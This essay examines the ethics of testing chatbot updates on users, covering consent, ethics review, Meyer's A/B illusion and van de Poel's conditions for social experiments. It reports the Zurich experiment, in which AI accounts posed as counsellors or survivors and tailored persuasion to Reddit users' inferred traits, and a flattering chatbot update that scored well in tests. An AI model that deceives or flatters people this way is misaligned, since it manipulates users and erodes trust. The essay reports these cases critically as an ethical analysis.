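Koko is an online service where people in distress ask other users for support. In October 2022 it let helpers use GPT-3 to draft replies, which they could edit, send or reject. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, the trial involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those people wrote alone, and response times fell by half, to well under a minute. Koko still stopped after a few days because the exchanges "felt kind of sterile" to its co-founder, Rob Morris.

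Morris described the trial on Twitter and wrote that it had stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages. Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived vulnerable people, and Edwards reported in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that critics found the trial deeply unethical. Morris replied that by "people" he had meant himself and his team. He said that Koko had explained the bot to users when they joined, and that every assisted message carried a note saying the helper had written it with Koko Bot.

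If that is accurate, Koko disclosed its use of AI, but a note attached to a finished reply does not explain the risks or let someone choose beforehand. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* reports that Morris also considered consent unnecessary because users had accepted the standard agreement. No ethics board approved the trial, and the law did not require one to. The reported results covered ratings and speed but not whether anyone felt better a week later. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told Gizmodo that failed experiments in digital mental health tend to go unpublished, so other companies cannot learn from them.

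Researchers at the University of Zurich went much further in hiding what they did. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed the 1,532 comments the accounts posted on 1,515 threads.

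The experiment tested three kinds of comment. The first was generic. The second was tailored to the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model guessed from their earlier posts. The third came from a model that the researchers had trained on comments that had previously won deltas. For each thread, the system wrote sixteen replies, a language model chose one through a series of comparisons, and an account posted it after a random delay. By Jaidka and Ahmed's count, 43 percent of the comments claimed a personal identity or experience, such as being a trauma counsellor or survivor. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account, so at least some users said that the bots had changed their minds.

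The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. Forum members learned of it from the moderators' announcement on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The draft paper was no longer publicly available, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

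People who use ChatGPT know they are talking to a machine, so a chatbot release involves less deception than the Zurich experiment did. But they may not know that the machine has changed, or that the company is comparing their behaviour with other people's. The consequences also differed, because a university researcher could receive a warning for breaking professional norms, while Koko answered to no comparable body.

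### Whether accepting the terms of service counts as consent

The Belmont Report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Facebook's Data Use Policy fell short on information. The version in force during the experiment did not contain the word "research", which Facebook added four months later. Grimmelmann and Henry point out that even the later policy mentioned research only as one of several "internal operations". It described no particular study or risk, named nobody to contact and offered no way to decline. It also covered only Facebook's use of data, whereas in the experiment Facebook had changed what people saw.

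Schroeder argues that informed consent has to be reasonably specific to the study, so even with a better policy, nobody can give it in advance for every experiment that a company may later think of. This is a serious difficulty for chatbots, because neither OpenAI nor someone who accepted ChatGPT's terms in 2023 could have known how a model released in 2026 would behave.

Users are also unlikely to understand what they are agreeing to, because few people read such documents. The Facebook policy ran to about 9,000 words. Their consent is also less voluntary than that of a research participant, who can normally leave a study without losing access to anything else. An adult can in principle stop using a chatbot, but people who rely on one at work or confide in it every night would lose a good deal by leaving, and most terms require them to accept the whole product or none of it.

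Some of the people affected have accepted no terms. An agent's user cannot consent for the people the agent emails or negotiates with. The Reddit users in the Zurich experiment had an agreement with Reddit but none with the university.

Depending on the country, terms of service may give a company permission to process data or change its product, but they do not amount to informed consent by the standards of research ethics. A company could come much closer by inviting adults to volunteer for a test group, telling them what kinds of change to expect and what could go wrong, and letting them return to the ordinary version at any time. The results would be less representative, because people who volunteer will differ from those who don't, but medical researchers face the same problem and still ask for consent.

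### What an ethics board would ask about an update

A board might not require a signed consent form for every update. The Common Rule allows it to waive or alter consent if a study involves no more than minimal risk and could not practicably go ahead otherwise. A risk is minimal if it is no greater than the risks people ordinarily face in daily life or routine examinations. A test of shorter answers to cooking questions would probably qualify, but a test of a warmer, more agreeable chatbot probably would not, because some users are deluded or suicidal.

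A weakness of the standard is that, as talking to chatbots becomes part of daily life, a company could argue that their risks are ordinary. The worse the existing products are, the more risk a new one could carry and still meet the standard. A sensible board would compare the new version with a reasonably safe alternative, not with the products people already tolerate.

The board would also ask the company to reduce the risk, and would then weigh the remaining risk against the benefits. For a chatbot, this could mean testing on staff and then on adult volunteers, keeping the old version running, and leaving out features such as long-term memory until the company knew how the new model behaved without them. The company would have to say what it hoped to learn, and if it could learn this from simulated conversations, there would be no reason to involve the public.

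Children need separate protection. In research covered by the Common Rule, investigators must generally seek a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, and a child's silence does not count as agreement. A company that does not know which of its users are children cannot seek either. People in crisis are even harder to protect, because they may be well when a test begins and in danger a month later. The company could keep them on a version it knows better, but it would have to examine private conversations more closely to find them. A review board would want to know who sees the results and whether anyone offers help.

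Then there is the question of when to stop. Suppose a company gives a new version to 100,000 randomly chosen users and keeps another 100,000 on the old one. In an ordinary week, reviewers find about 20 people in each group whose delusions the chatbot has encouraged. Chance alone makes the two counts differ, with a standard deviation of about

√(20 + 20) ≈ 6.3

The company might therefore decide to stop if the new version's weekly count exceeds the old one's by 13, which is about two standard deviations. If the versions are equally safe, this will happen by chance about one week in fifty. Over ten weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly one in five, so medical researchers who check their results repeatedly often set stricter limits for the early checks. A board would want the rule in writing before the test, because a company that has already announced a launch has a strong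 incentive to explain away a bad week. For the same reason, Grimmelmann and Henry wanted reviewers whose rejections management could not overturn.

Companies make too many small changes for a board to debate each one at length, and defenders of A/B tests warn that heavy review of experiments would push companies to change products without testing them. A board could approve whole classes of low-risk tests at once and keep full review for changes to emotional tone, health advice, or the treatment of minors.

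If the company had a good reason not to explain a test beforehand, perhaps because people would behave differently if they knew, the board could require it to tell each participant afterwards which version they had used, when, and what the company had found. Someone who left a job or stopped a medicine on the advice of a faulty version could then reconsider that decision. An announcement on the company's website is a poor substitute, since many of the people affected will never read it.

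## The view that testing on users is better than untested change

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks people are mistaken when they find it more suspicious to assign users at random to one of two practices than to impose one of those practices, untested, on everyone. *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (Meyer, 2015) calls this mistake the "A/B illusion". An example would be objecting to a company that gives a new chatbot to a random half of its users and compares the two halves, but not to a company that gives it to everybody at once. The full release exposes twice as many people and teaches the company less, though it usually doesn't come as close to being research on people.

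### Meyer's argument

In a newspaper article with Christopher Chabris, Meyer imagined a chief executive who worries that some employees save too little for retirement. The executive suspects that a letter telling them what colleagues their age save would encourage them to save more. If everyone gets the letter and savings rise, nobody will know whether the letter was the reason. The executive can find out by sending it to a random half of employees, but only without announcing the comparison, because employees who knew about it might behave differently.

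Meyer's follow-up post, *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015), explains the reasoning. The executive may send everyone either the old letter or the new one. In the trial, each employee gets a letter that the executive was free to send anyway, so deciding who gets which by coin toss should not cause outrage. The employees have not consented to the trial, but they would not have consented to a new letter for everyone either, and they could not have given informed consent to it because nobody knew what it would do. *Terracotta*, a paper about a tool for classroom research, similarly argues that when a teacher tries something new on a whole class, "a sort of uncontrolled experiment is taking place", and the pupils run the same risk of getting the worse method.

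Meyer limited the argument in replies to critics. The law professor Ryan Calo objected that firms sometimes experiment to get more money out of people. Meyer answered that the argument covers only low-risk tests of how a practice affects the people subject to it, and only when asking for consent would spoil the results. Meyer also favours independent review before such tests and an explanation to participants afterwards, so the argument is compatible with much of research ethics. Another critic pointed to the history of experiments on vulnerable people. Meyer replied that if a company's users are vulnerable, making an untested change for all of them should be just as worrying as an experiment.

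### Whether people really dislike experiments

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies, with 5,873 participants, that tested whether the illusion exists. Each participant read a short story about a decision and rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wants to reduce infections from catheters. One group read that the director prints safety precautions on the back of every doctor's badge, and rated this 3.93 on average. A second group read that the director puts up posters, and rated this 4.35. A third group read that the director randomly assigns patients to one or the other to see which saves more lives, and rated this 2.74.

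The stories did not mention consent, but 18 percent of the people who judged a test complained that nobody had asked or told the patients, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those who judged a policy for everyone. Doctors, nurses and other health workers showed the same pattern as the general public.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose a restaurant randomly gives each diner a dessert with dairy or one with peanuts. If 30 percent cannot eat dairy and another 30 percent cannot eat peanuts, 60 percent will object to the experiment because of one of the desserts, even though none of them objects to experiments in general. The 2019 figures fit this explanation fairly well. The last column below adds the percentages who objected to each policy, which gives the maximum who could have objected to at least one.

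| Scenario in the 2019 study | Object to A | Object to B | Object to the test | A and B added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% | 38.8% |
| Driverless cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% | 24.3% |
| Poverty relief | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% | 34.7% |

Dietvorst and colleagues re-analysed seven of the nine scenarios, estimating how each person would have rated the policy they liked less. The average estimate was 3.44, against 3.48 for the experiments, so the aversion to experiments disappeared. They thought the hospital and medication stories had a different flaw, because the director knowingly withholds a cheap, possibly life-saving measure from some patients only in the test. *Critical Condition* describes six earlier studies of corporate experiments by the same three researchers. When participants accepted every policy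 in an experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception and no consent.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the test. In four of five scenarios, all except driverless cars, people on average rated the test lower than whichever policy they liked less. About 24 percent of participants objected to the test but to neither policy, which the dessert example cannot explain. But 37 percent ranked the test as the best of the three options.

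Researchers have since disagreed about how robust this aversion is. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, reported seven further studies with 5,200 participants. An exact replication of an original study found the aversion again, but six variations did not. The changes included putting the story in the past tense and recruiting people in more countries, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the team had changed too many things at once for anyone to tell which mattered, and that some of its measures did show aversion.

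Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 clinicians and members of the public early in the Covid-19 pandemic for *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*. Depending on the scenario, 28 to 57 percent rated a trial comparing two treatments below both treatments, and 6 to 35 percent rated it above both. The researchers found little aversion to trials of Covid drugs and vaccines, perhaps because everyone could see that doctors did not yet know what worked. If so, a chatbot company might meet less hostility to its trials by admitting how little it knows about a new version.

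People also seem more willing to choose an experiment than to call it the most moral option. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, studied a German scheme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. Only 39 percent of participants judged a randomised test the most moral way to run it. In a second group, whose votes could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72 percent chose the test, as did 67 percent of a small group of officials and charity workers. However, participants stood to earn money later by predicting the results, and they were choosing for other people, whereas chatbot users, like the households, are the people being tested on.

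Some people do object to experiments as such, but how many depends heavily on the setting and the wording, and none of these studies covered chatbots. Meyer's argument is about what people ought to object to, so it would hold even if nobody had the illusion.

### One percent first

The argument applies easily to chatbots. If a company may lawfully give version B to everyone, it may give B to one percent of users first, which for ChatGPT is about 12 million people. The other 99 percent keep the old version and serve as a comparison group, which the company would lose by releasing B to everyone. If B is better, the comparison group gets it a few weeks later.

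How much harm the test prevents depends on what happens next. Suppose that version B harms a share h of the N people who use it, that the company tests it on a share f, and that d is the probability that the test leads the company to withdraw it. The expected number of people harmed is

N × h × [f + (1 − f)(1 − d)]

A change that harms one ChatGPT user in 10,000 would harm 120,000 people if everyone got it. If the company tests it on one percent of users first and d is 0.9, the number falls to about 13,000. If d is 0.25, it is about 90,000, and if d is zero, the test makes no difference. A company can therefore follow Meyer's advice to test and still protect hardly anyone if it measures the wrong thing or ignores the result.

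The sum also assumes that the company would otherwise have released B. But when tests are easy to run, a company can try versions it would never have dared to release to everyone. A hundred tests on one percent of users each add up to as many exposures as one full release. Testing those extra versions should be compared with leaving the chatbot unchanged.

Meyer accepts that leaving things alone, or stopping them, is sometimes right. If Facebook arranged its News Feed to swing an election, it should stop rather than run an experiment to measure the effect. The same applies to a chatbot designed to make lonely people reluctant to log off. The harder cases are chatbots that suit most users but endanger a few, such as a warmer version that encourages someone's delusions. Meyer thinks that some innovations should go through staged trials before release, as drugs do, and that digital companies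 have a stronger duty than most to run advance tests because testing costs them little. Such trials can still miss effects that are subtle or slow to appear.

The choice of measure matters as much as the decision to test. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter on online experiments, opens with an example in which Microsoft used logs from its search engine Bing to compare its usual advertisements with ones that had longer titles. Logs suit that question well because it is about what people do on the page, but they are much less suited to finding out whether a chatbot's advice ended a friendship. OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 also went through an A/B test, and the users in it liked the new version. Testing on more people would not have helped, because the flattery improved the test results.

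Finally, someone has to act on the result in the users' interest. Riot Games ran randomised tests in *League of Legends* to learn what reduces harassment between players, and Meyer praises it for being unusually open about them. But the same method would work as well for a company that wanted to know which tone of voice sells the most subscriptions. Meyer therefore says that if a company learns something important and changes nothing, it must sometimes at least tell its users, so they can decide whether to keep using the product.

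The low-risk requirement is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that A/B tests usually carry little risk, but recommends consent, or an explanation afterwards, for sensitive subjects. Unlike a health agency testing two posters, a company testing a chatbot cannot know what subjects people will discuss with it.

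### The chatbot as a product

Some defenders of ordinary testing go further and say that research ethics is the wrong standard. They see a chatbot as a product, like a car or a kettle. Consumer protection law forbids its maker to mislead buyers, and liability law can make the maker pay if a defect injures someone. Neither depends on whether the maker was trying to learn anything. This is an advantage, because a harmful update is then judged the same way whether or not the company tested it, so the company gains nothing by avoiding tests.

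Liability mostly applies after an injury, though, and the injured person usually has to show that the product caused it. That is difficult for someone who was already unwell, especially when the company holds the only data that compare versions. A small harm to each of a million people may never reach a court. Liability can also discourage a company from looking for harm, since a test that finds harm may become evidence against the company.

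A cruder form of the product view is that private companies may change their services as they see fit because users have accepted the terms. In the debate over Facebook's emotion experiment, Puschmann and Bozdag argued against this in *All the world's a laboratory*, saying that Facebook had hardly any competition and that many people relied on it completely, as they would on a public service. Chatbot companies do compete, but people who rely on one chatbot may still find it hard to leave.

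Puschmann and Bozdag also warned that a company can learn from testing which kind of persuasion works on which person, and could sell this knowledge or use it in politics. Product law is poorly suited to this problem because a very persuasive chatbot may have no defect.

Research ethics and consumer protection law can both apply to the same test. Grimmelmann and Henry based their complaint about Facebook on research ethics, but they sent it to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. Similarly, a carmaker that tests new brakes on a public road has duties both to its customers and to the people it is testing on.

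### Whether the word "experiment" adds anything

In *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?*, the philosopher Martin Peterson doubts that it helps to call new technologies experiments at all, and criticises three possible reasons for doing so. In Peterson's view, the label has no bearing on the traditional question of whether a technology is morally acceptable. A chatbot that talks someone out of taking their medicine does the same harm whether or not anyone calls its release an experiment.

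Mollen cites other scholars who complain that people have stretched the concept until it explains nothing. If every new thing with uncertain effects is an experiment, so are a restaurant's new menu and a government's new tax. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* (2016) argues that in ordinary experiments the experimenter stands outside the system and controls it, but nobody stands outside society when a new technology enters it. This distinction fits a full chatbot release well, since the company reacts to its users and rivals as much as they react to it. It applies less to an A/B test, where the company controls who gets which version.

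In *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), Ibo van de Poel defended the proposal that Peterson attacked. Mollen explains that people who call a new technology a social experiment want to draw attention to how uncertain its effects are and to the need to learn from them. Until a chatbot's effects on its users are known, nobody can say with confidence whether the chatbot is acceptable, but people can still ask whether releasing it is an acceptable way to find out. The answer depends on how many users are exposed, who is watching and whether anyone can stop the release.

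Peterson could reply that these are simply parts of the traditional question. That seems right, but people easily forget them once a product is on sale. Peterson's textbook, as Oxford University Press summarises it, contrasts formal assessment of a technology before its introduction, which the United States practised from 1972 to 1995, with treating the technology as a continuing experiment that people must keep monitoring. A law can require monitoring without calling the technology an experiment, as the European Union's AI Act does for systems it classes as high-risk.

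The word "experiment" may also affect people's judgement. The stories in the 2019 studies used it for the random tests but not for the policies imposed on everyone, and Meyer and colleagues suspect that the word itself put some participants off. Critics who call a full release an uncontrolled experiment apply the word to a change imposed on everyone as well. Meyer would have little reason to object, having argued all along that an untested change for everyone deserves at least as much suspicion as a test.

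## The view that release is a social experiment that can be run responsibly

Someone who accepts that a mass release is an experiment can still think it acceptable if it is run carefully enough. Philosophers and sociologists of technology began asking what that care would involve decades before ChatGPT, when they were considering nuclear plants, dams and genetically modified crops. Ibo van de Poel gives the most detailed answer, which keeps the principles of research ethics but drops the rule that every subject must consent. Peterson's objection to the word "experiment" does not affect most of this answer, because van de Poel's conditions could apply to a release whatever we call it.

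### Society as a laboratory

Martin and Schinzinger's 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering* described engineering as social experimentation. According to van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), they concluded that engineers need the informed consent of the people their work affects.

In *Society as a laboratory*, the sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994) started from the freedom scientists have had since the seventeenth century to make mistakes in a laboratory, because the effects stay there or are too small to matter outside. An organisation that puts a new technology to work before anyone knows how it will behave is still experimenting, but the effects are no longer contained. It usually says that it is only applying established knowledge. Krohn and Weyer call this an "implicit experiment", in which society bears the risk of scientific error. Their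 earlier German article, *Gesellschaft als Labor*, added that the failures become an irreversible part of society's development.

Krohn and Weyer's examples include a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, which started when someone used a candle to look for leaks. A major safety study the year before had not included burning cable insulation among the possible causes of a large accident. When engineers added it to their simulations, they found unexpected weaknesses in almost all American reactors. Krohn and Weyer point out that only the accidents that safety theories are meant to prevent can fully test those theories. A chatbot company has the same difficulty with failures it has not thought of.

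Krohn and Weyer call a social change an experiment only if it involves hypotheses about what will happen, a situation that allows someone to test them and observe the effects, and an organised research process. They prefer to call changes without such a process "hazardous evolutionary changes". A staged rollout with planned measurements would meet this definition of an experiment, but a silent update after which the company waits for complaints probably would not. Gross and Krohn later argued, in *Society as Experiment*, for a notion of experiment that is not modelled on the laboratory.

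Van de Poel's own definition is looser: a technology is experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. People now have experience with most aspects of nuclear power, though not with storing its waste for up to 10,000 years. Chatbots have been in wide use since 2022, but a company that replaces its model every few weeks never gains much experience with any one version.

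### Why van de Poel gives up individual consent

In van de Poel's view, introducing such a technology is an experiment whether or not anyone intends one, so the choice is whether to run it deliberately and carefully. Individual consent cannot be the main test of whether the experiment is run carefully, because nobody can list everyone a new technology may affect. Even with a complete list, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however much society stood to gain. This problem is rarer in medicine, where the patient usually bears the risk alone, but the neighbours of a chemical plant share its risks and cannot each decide whether it opens. Consent also requires that someone can describe the risks, and those of an experimental technology may be unknown. Medical researchers usually know at least what kinds of effect to look for.

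The argument about vetoes is weaker for chatbots than for chemical plants, because one user can refuse an update without stopping anyone else from getting it, as long as the company keeps the old version running. The argument still applies to collective effects, such as what happens to homework when every pupil has a chatbot. Companies therefore have a reason to consider more than consent, but they should still ask users for it where they can.

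Martin and Schinzinger partly anticipated this difficulty. They proposed that when the people affected can't be identified, engineers should publish the information a rational person would need to decide, and a group with similar interests and exposure should consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel replies that this information may not exist. It is also unclear whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, a single member could again veto the experiment, and if a majority is enough, the result is no longer really informed consent.

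Van de Poel therefore went back to four principles from medical ethics: non-maleficence (doing no harm), beneficence (doing good), respect for autonomy, and justice. He sorted the obligations in the main research-ethics codes under these principles and then reworded them for technology, some considerably. The medical codes require the benefits to outweigh the risks, but van de Poel asks only for a reasonable expectation of social benefit, because unknown benefits and risks can't be compared. The codes also assume a qualified experimenter, whereas a new technology involves engineers, companies and governments, so he requires a clear division of responsibilities among them.

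The result is a list of sixteen conditions. The right-hand column applies each of them to a chatbot.

| Condition | What it would require of a chatbot rollout |
|---|---|
| **Non-maleficence** | |
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn | Finish simulations, staff trials and small volunteer studies first |
| 2. Monitoring, with privacy protected | Look for harm as well as usage, and limit who can read chats |
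| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Keep the old version running and name someone who can order a rollback |
| 4. Containment of risks | Limit risky features, such as what an agent may do without approval |
| 5. Conscious scaling up | Enlarge the audience in steps and study each one |
| 6. Flexibility and no lock-in | Let users take their history to another chatbot |
| 7. No loss of resilience | Check that schools, clinics and users can still manage without it |
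| **Beneficence** | |
| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Name a benefit other than revenue |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Settle who monitors, evaluates and stops the rollout |
| **Autonomy** | |
| 10. Informed subjects | Tell users in the chat what has changed and what is uncertain |
| 11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies | Get permission from a body that answers to the public |
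| 12. Influence for subjects | Give users a say in the design, the evaluation and the decision to stop |
| 13. Withdrawal | Let users return to the old version without penalty |
| **Justice** | |
| 14. Protection of vulnerable people | Leave them out, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit |
| 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Avoid testing on free users what only subscribers will get |
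| 16. Reversible harm, or compensation | Correct bad advice and pay for lasting damage |

### An invented rollout

Suppose a company with 200 million weekly users wants its chatbot to offer evening check-ins. The chatbot would remember what people had told it and write to them at night to ask how they were. If a user seemed to be in danger, it would also message a friend the user had named. The feature might comfort lonely people or leave some of them lonelier.

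Under condition 1, the company would have to try other reasonable ways of finding out. Simulated conversations could show whether the chatbot gives bad advice at midnight, but not whether someone stops phoning their sister after two months of check-ins. The company needs real people for that, though it could begin with a few thousand adult volunteers. The length of such a study is open to dispute, since a year may seem reasonable to a psychologist but far too long to a company whose rival is launching in the spring.

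Conscious scaling up, condition 5, is easier to put into numbers. Suppose that n people have tried the feature and none has suffered a particular harm. The true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because only above that rate would the company have had a better than 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. If m people take part in the next stage, the expected number of cases is then at most about

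3 × m/n

Going from 20,000 users to 200,000 would therefore harm about 30 people at worst, while going straight to 200 million could harm 30,000. A company that began with 2,000 volunteers and multiplied the audience by ten each time would reach 200 million in five steps. If it watched each group for three months before expanding, the full release would come after fifteen months.

The calculation assumes that the company notices the harm, that later users resemble earlier ones, and that the chatbot stays the same. The company would have to freeze the model behind the check-ins for more than a year for the last assumption to hold. Otherwise, its last group would be testing a different chatbot from its first.

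To be able to stop (condition 3), the company should build the check-ins so that engineers can switch them off without changing anything else. Ensuring that the company is willing to stop is harder, because by the time 20 million people have the feature, it may have promised investors that the feature will bring in subscribers. Some users may also be upset if a nightly message suddenly ends, so the company would need a plan for winding the feature down.

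Condition 11 requires approval from a democratically legitimate body. Neither the company's directors nor a safety committee they appoint qualifies. A health regulator that answers to a parliament might, but a Danish regulator cannot give permission on behalf of Brazilians, and some countries have no democratic body to ask. The company could start in one country whose regulator had agreed and add others as their regulators agreed. Van de Poel leaves open how societies should organise the public debate behind such decisions.

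Joost Mollen, whose work on testing language models in real use supports part of the case for iterative deployment, offers a useful standard for withdrawal (condition 13). His dissertation, *Prototype Ethics* (2025), discusses experimental houses on the Delft University of Technology campus whose residents are also research subjects and can leave the experiment only by moving out. Mollen counts this as a penalty because withdrawing leaves them worse off than before they joined. By the same standard, a user who turns off the check-ins should not lose years of saved conversations or pay more for the ordinary chatbot. The company can delete what the chatbot has stored about that person, but if it has already trained a model on the conversations, their influence is much harder to remove.

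Compensation (condition 16) raises a problem of proof. Suppose that in three months 60 of 20,000 people with check-ins need hospital treatment for a mental health crisis, compared with 40 of 20,000 people without them. If the difference is not due to chance, the feature caused about 20 of the 60 cases, but nobody can tell which 20. The company could pay all 60 people a third of their losses, since

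(60 − 40)/60 = 1/3

This is rough justice, because some people would get money for harm the feature did not cause and the others would get too little. Long delays make it even less fair. France did not offer compensation for its nuclear tests in the Algerian Sahara until 2010, about half a century later. By then, Mollen notes, many people affected had died or were difficult to identify.

### Who learns and who bears the risk

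Mollen's earlier article on language models in real use raises ethical objections that would apply even to a rollout as slow as this hypothetical one. Mollen deliberately sets aside the idea of technology as a social experiment and writes about tests that people run to learn something, but the hypothetical rollout is also such a test.

One objection is that companies keep much of what they learn private, so outside researchers cannot replicate it. Companies also choose what to study, so one that wants subscribers may study which check-ins bring people back without asking whether those people see less of their friends. Even a public body's own trial of a commercial chatbot may mainly benefit the company that sells it.

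The Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to register their studies publicly and publish the results. Van de Poel lists both duties when sorting the codes but includes neither in the sixteen conditions, so a company could meet all sixteen and publish nothing. For chatbots, this looks like a mistake, because other companies may be about to release the same feature and could learn from the results.

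Researchers in real-world settings also often cannot tell who their subjects are. A chatbot company can see its users' accounts but often doesn't know which belong to children or people in crisis. Mollen calls this the identification problem and shows that it affects not only consent but also the right to withdraw, the weighing of risks against benefits, and the duty to tell people afterwards what happened. The problem is usually smaller online than on a street. Facebook, for example, could choose exactly which profiles to include in its emotion experiment. Mollen thinks failing to identify subjects is worse when researchers have such control and do not use it.

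Opting out is hard if an employer or a government office uses the chatbot. Mollen's dissertation uses the term "coupling" to explain what is wrong with this. Coupling means tying together two options that people could otherwise choose separately. When Dutch police tested technology for predicting violence in a nightlife street in Eindhoven, nobody could visit the street without becoming part of the test. Coupling is more suspect when people would have to give up something important to avoid the experiment. It is also easier to undo in software than in a street, because two people can use different versions of a website at the same time. A company that updates everyone and retires the old model has therefore usually chosen to couple using the chatbot with taking part in the experiment.

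Finally, the people who bear the risks may not be the ones who benefit. Mollen worries that companies will run tests where regulation is weak or where people know little about the dangers. The company and its later customers would then benefit most from the results.

### People who never used the chatbot

In the invented rollout, the friend who gets an alarming message at two in the morning has not agreed to take part. The message may be a false alarm, or may reveal something the user would have preferred to keep private. Mollen counts people as involved in an experiment if it influences them or their surroundings, even unintentionally, and calls those it affects unintentionally "research bystanders". In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road near Tempe, Arizona. Neither Uber nor the state had told the public about the tests.

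With a chatbot, this definition could cover almost everyone, including colleagues who read its reports and a husband whose wife asks it whether to leave him. The company cannot ask them all, but when its chatbot contacts someone directly, as with the friend, the message could make clear that an AI system wrote it and include a way to stop further messages and reach a human. The husband has no similar option, because the chatbot affects him only through his wife's decision. He has to rely on the company to look for this kind of harm and correct its causes.

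Researchers who use bots on social media also cannot control who interacts with the bots, because the bots' posts are usually public, as *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) points out. The paper leaves open whether the researchers, the platform or both should be liable for harm.

Some harm falls on a group as a whole. If members of a debating forum start to suspect that their opponents are machines, the forum suffers even if no individual member can show they were harmed. For this reason, Jaidka and Ahmed suggest after the Zurich experiment that researchers may need to consult the community, disclose AI authorship and stop bots from posing as people with invented identities. Collective approval has an advantage over individual consent here because a parliament or a forum's members can speak for people who will never open the chatbot.

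### Conditions without weights

Van de Poel treats the conditions as prima facie obligations, which bind unless a stronger moral reason overrides them. Van de Poel gives them no weights and warns against using them as a checklist. Adding up a score would be pointless, because a rollout could meet fourteen of the sixteen while giving users no way to withdraw and the public no say.

The conditions also conflict. Closer monitoring means less privacy. Leaving vulnerable people out of the trial protects them for the moment, but the company does not learn how the feature affects them. Scaling slowly limits harm but keeps a useful feature from people who would benefit. A company that settles these conflicts alone will easily let its launch date override the other concerns.

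A company may be unable to get democratic approval for a chatbot with a billion users, or to give its subjects real influence over the experiment. Van de Poel could answer that a company that cannot meet these conditions for a billion people should release to fewer, which seems right for most new features. That answer is harder to accept when the feature might save lives, because the delay then harms people too.

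A majority can also approve an experiment that sacrifices individuals. Van de Poel acknowledges this danger of a tyranny of the majority and relies on the other conditions for autonomy and justice to prevent it. Suppose a parliament approves the check-ins because most people like them, but one user in 1,000 becomes seriously dependent. Among 200 million users, that is 200,000 people. They would have the right to withdraw, but dependent users are among the least likely to do so. Condition 14 would be their main protection, and it would help them only if the company could find them.

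### Turning the conditions into procedures

The most direct attempt to apply the framework to AI concerns education. Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, a team that includes van de Poel, group the sixteen conditions into four procedures:

- **Gradual testing.** Researchers test prototypes first, then run a field experiment, and then repeat it with a representative sample.
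- **Detection of side effects.** Pupils and teachers can easily report problems. Where teachers supervise less, researchers must ask about problems themselves.
- **Explanation.** Researchers state in advance why the product should work, who is responsible for what, and when they will stop.
- **Democratic oversight.** An ethics committee works with an advisory council of students and staff, and passes riskier cases to a public committee.

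How strictly these apply depends on how much the software does without a teacher, on a scale from 1 to 6. Gradual testing is recommended at the lower levels and required from level 4, where the teacher sometimes hands oversight to the software. From level 3, the committee or the council may refer a case to the public committee, and at level 6, where the teacher supervises nothing, they must. This referral process is modeled on the American system for biological hazards, in which local committees can send high-risk proposals to a national body that holds public hearings.

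The scale supplies some of the weights that the sixteen conditions lack, but a general chatbot has no fixed place on it. The same product may help a teacher plan a lesson and talk to a pupil alone at night. If a committee classified chatbots by their least supervised use, almost every consumer chatbot would need a public hearing. Dekker and colleagues have not yet tested the procedures on real cases, and the public committee would be a new institution. They also accept that the trials may have to happen after a product is on sale.

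Stanford University already has a working review, though it covers research proposals rather than products. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and Levi, 2021) describes a panel that considers harm to society, which ordinary ethics boards are not designed to assess. Researchers must complete the review before they can receive money from a major AI funding programme at the university. In surveys and interviews, 58 percent of the researchers felt that it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to use it again. These opinions do not show that the review prevented harm. The panel's power also comes from its control over grants, which a company that pays for its own releases does not need.

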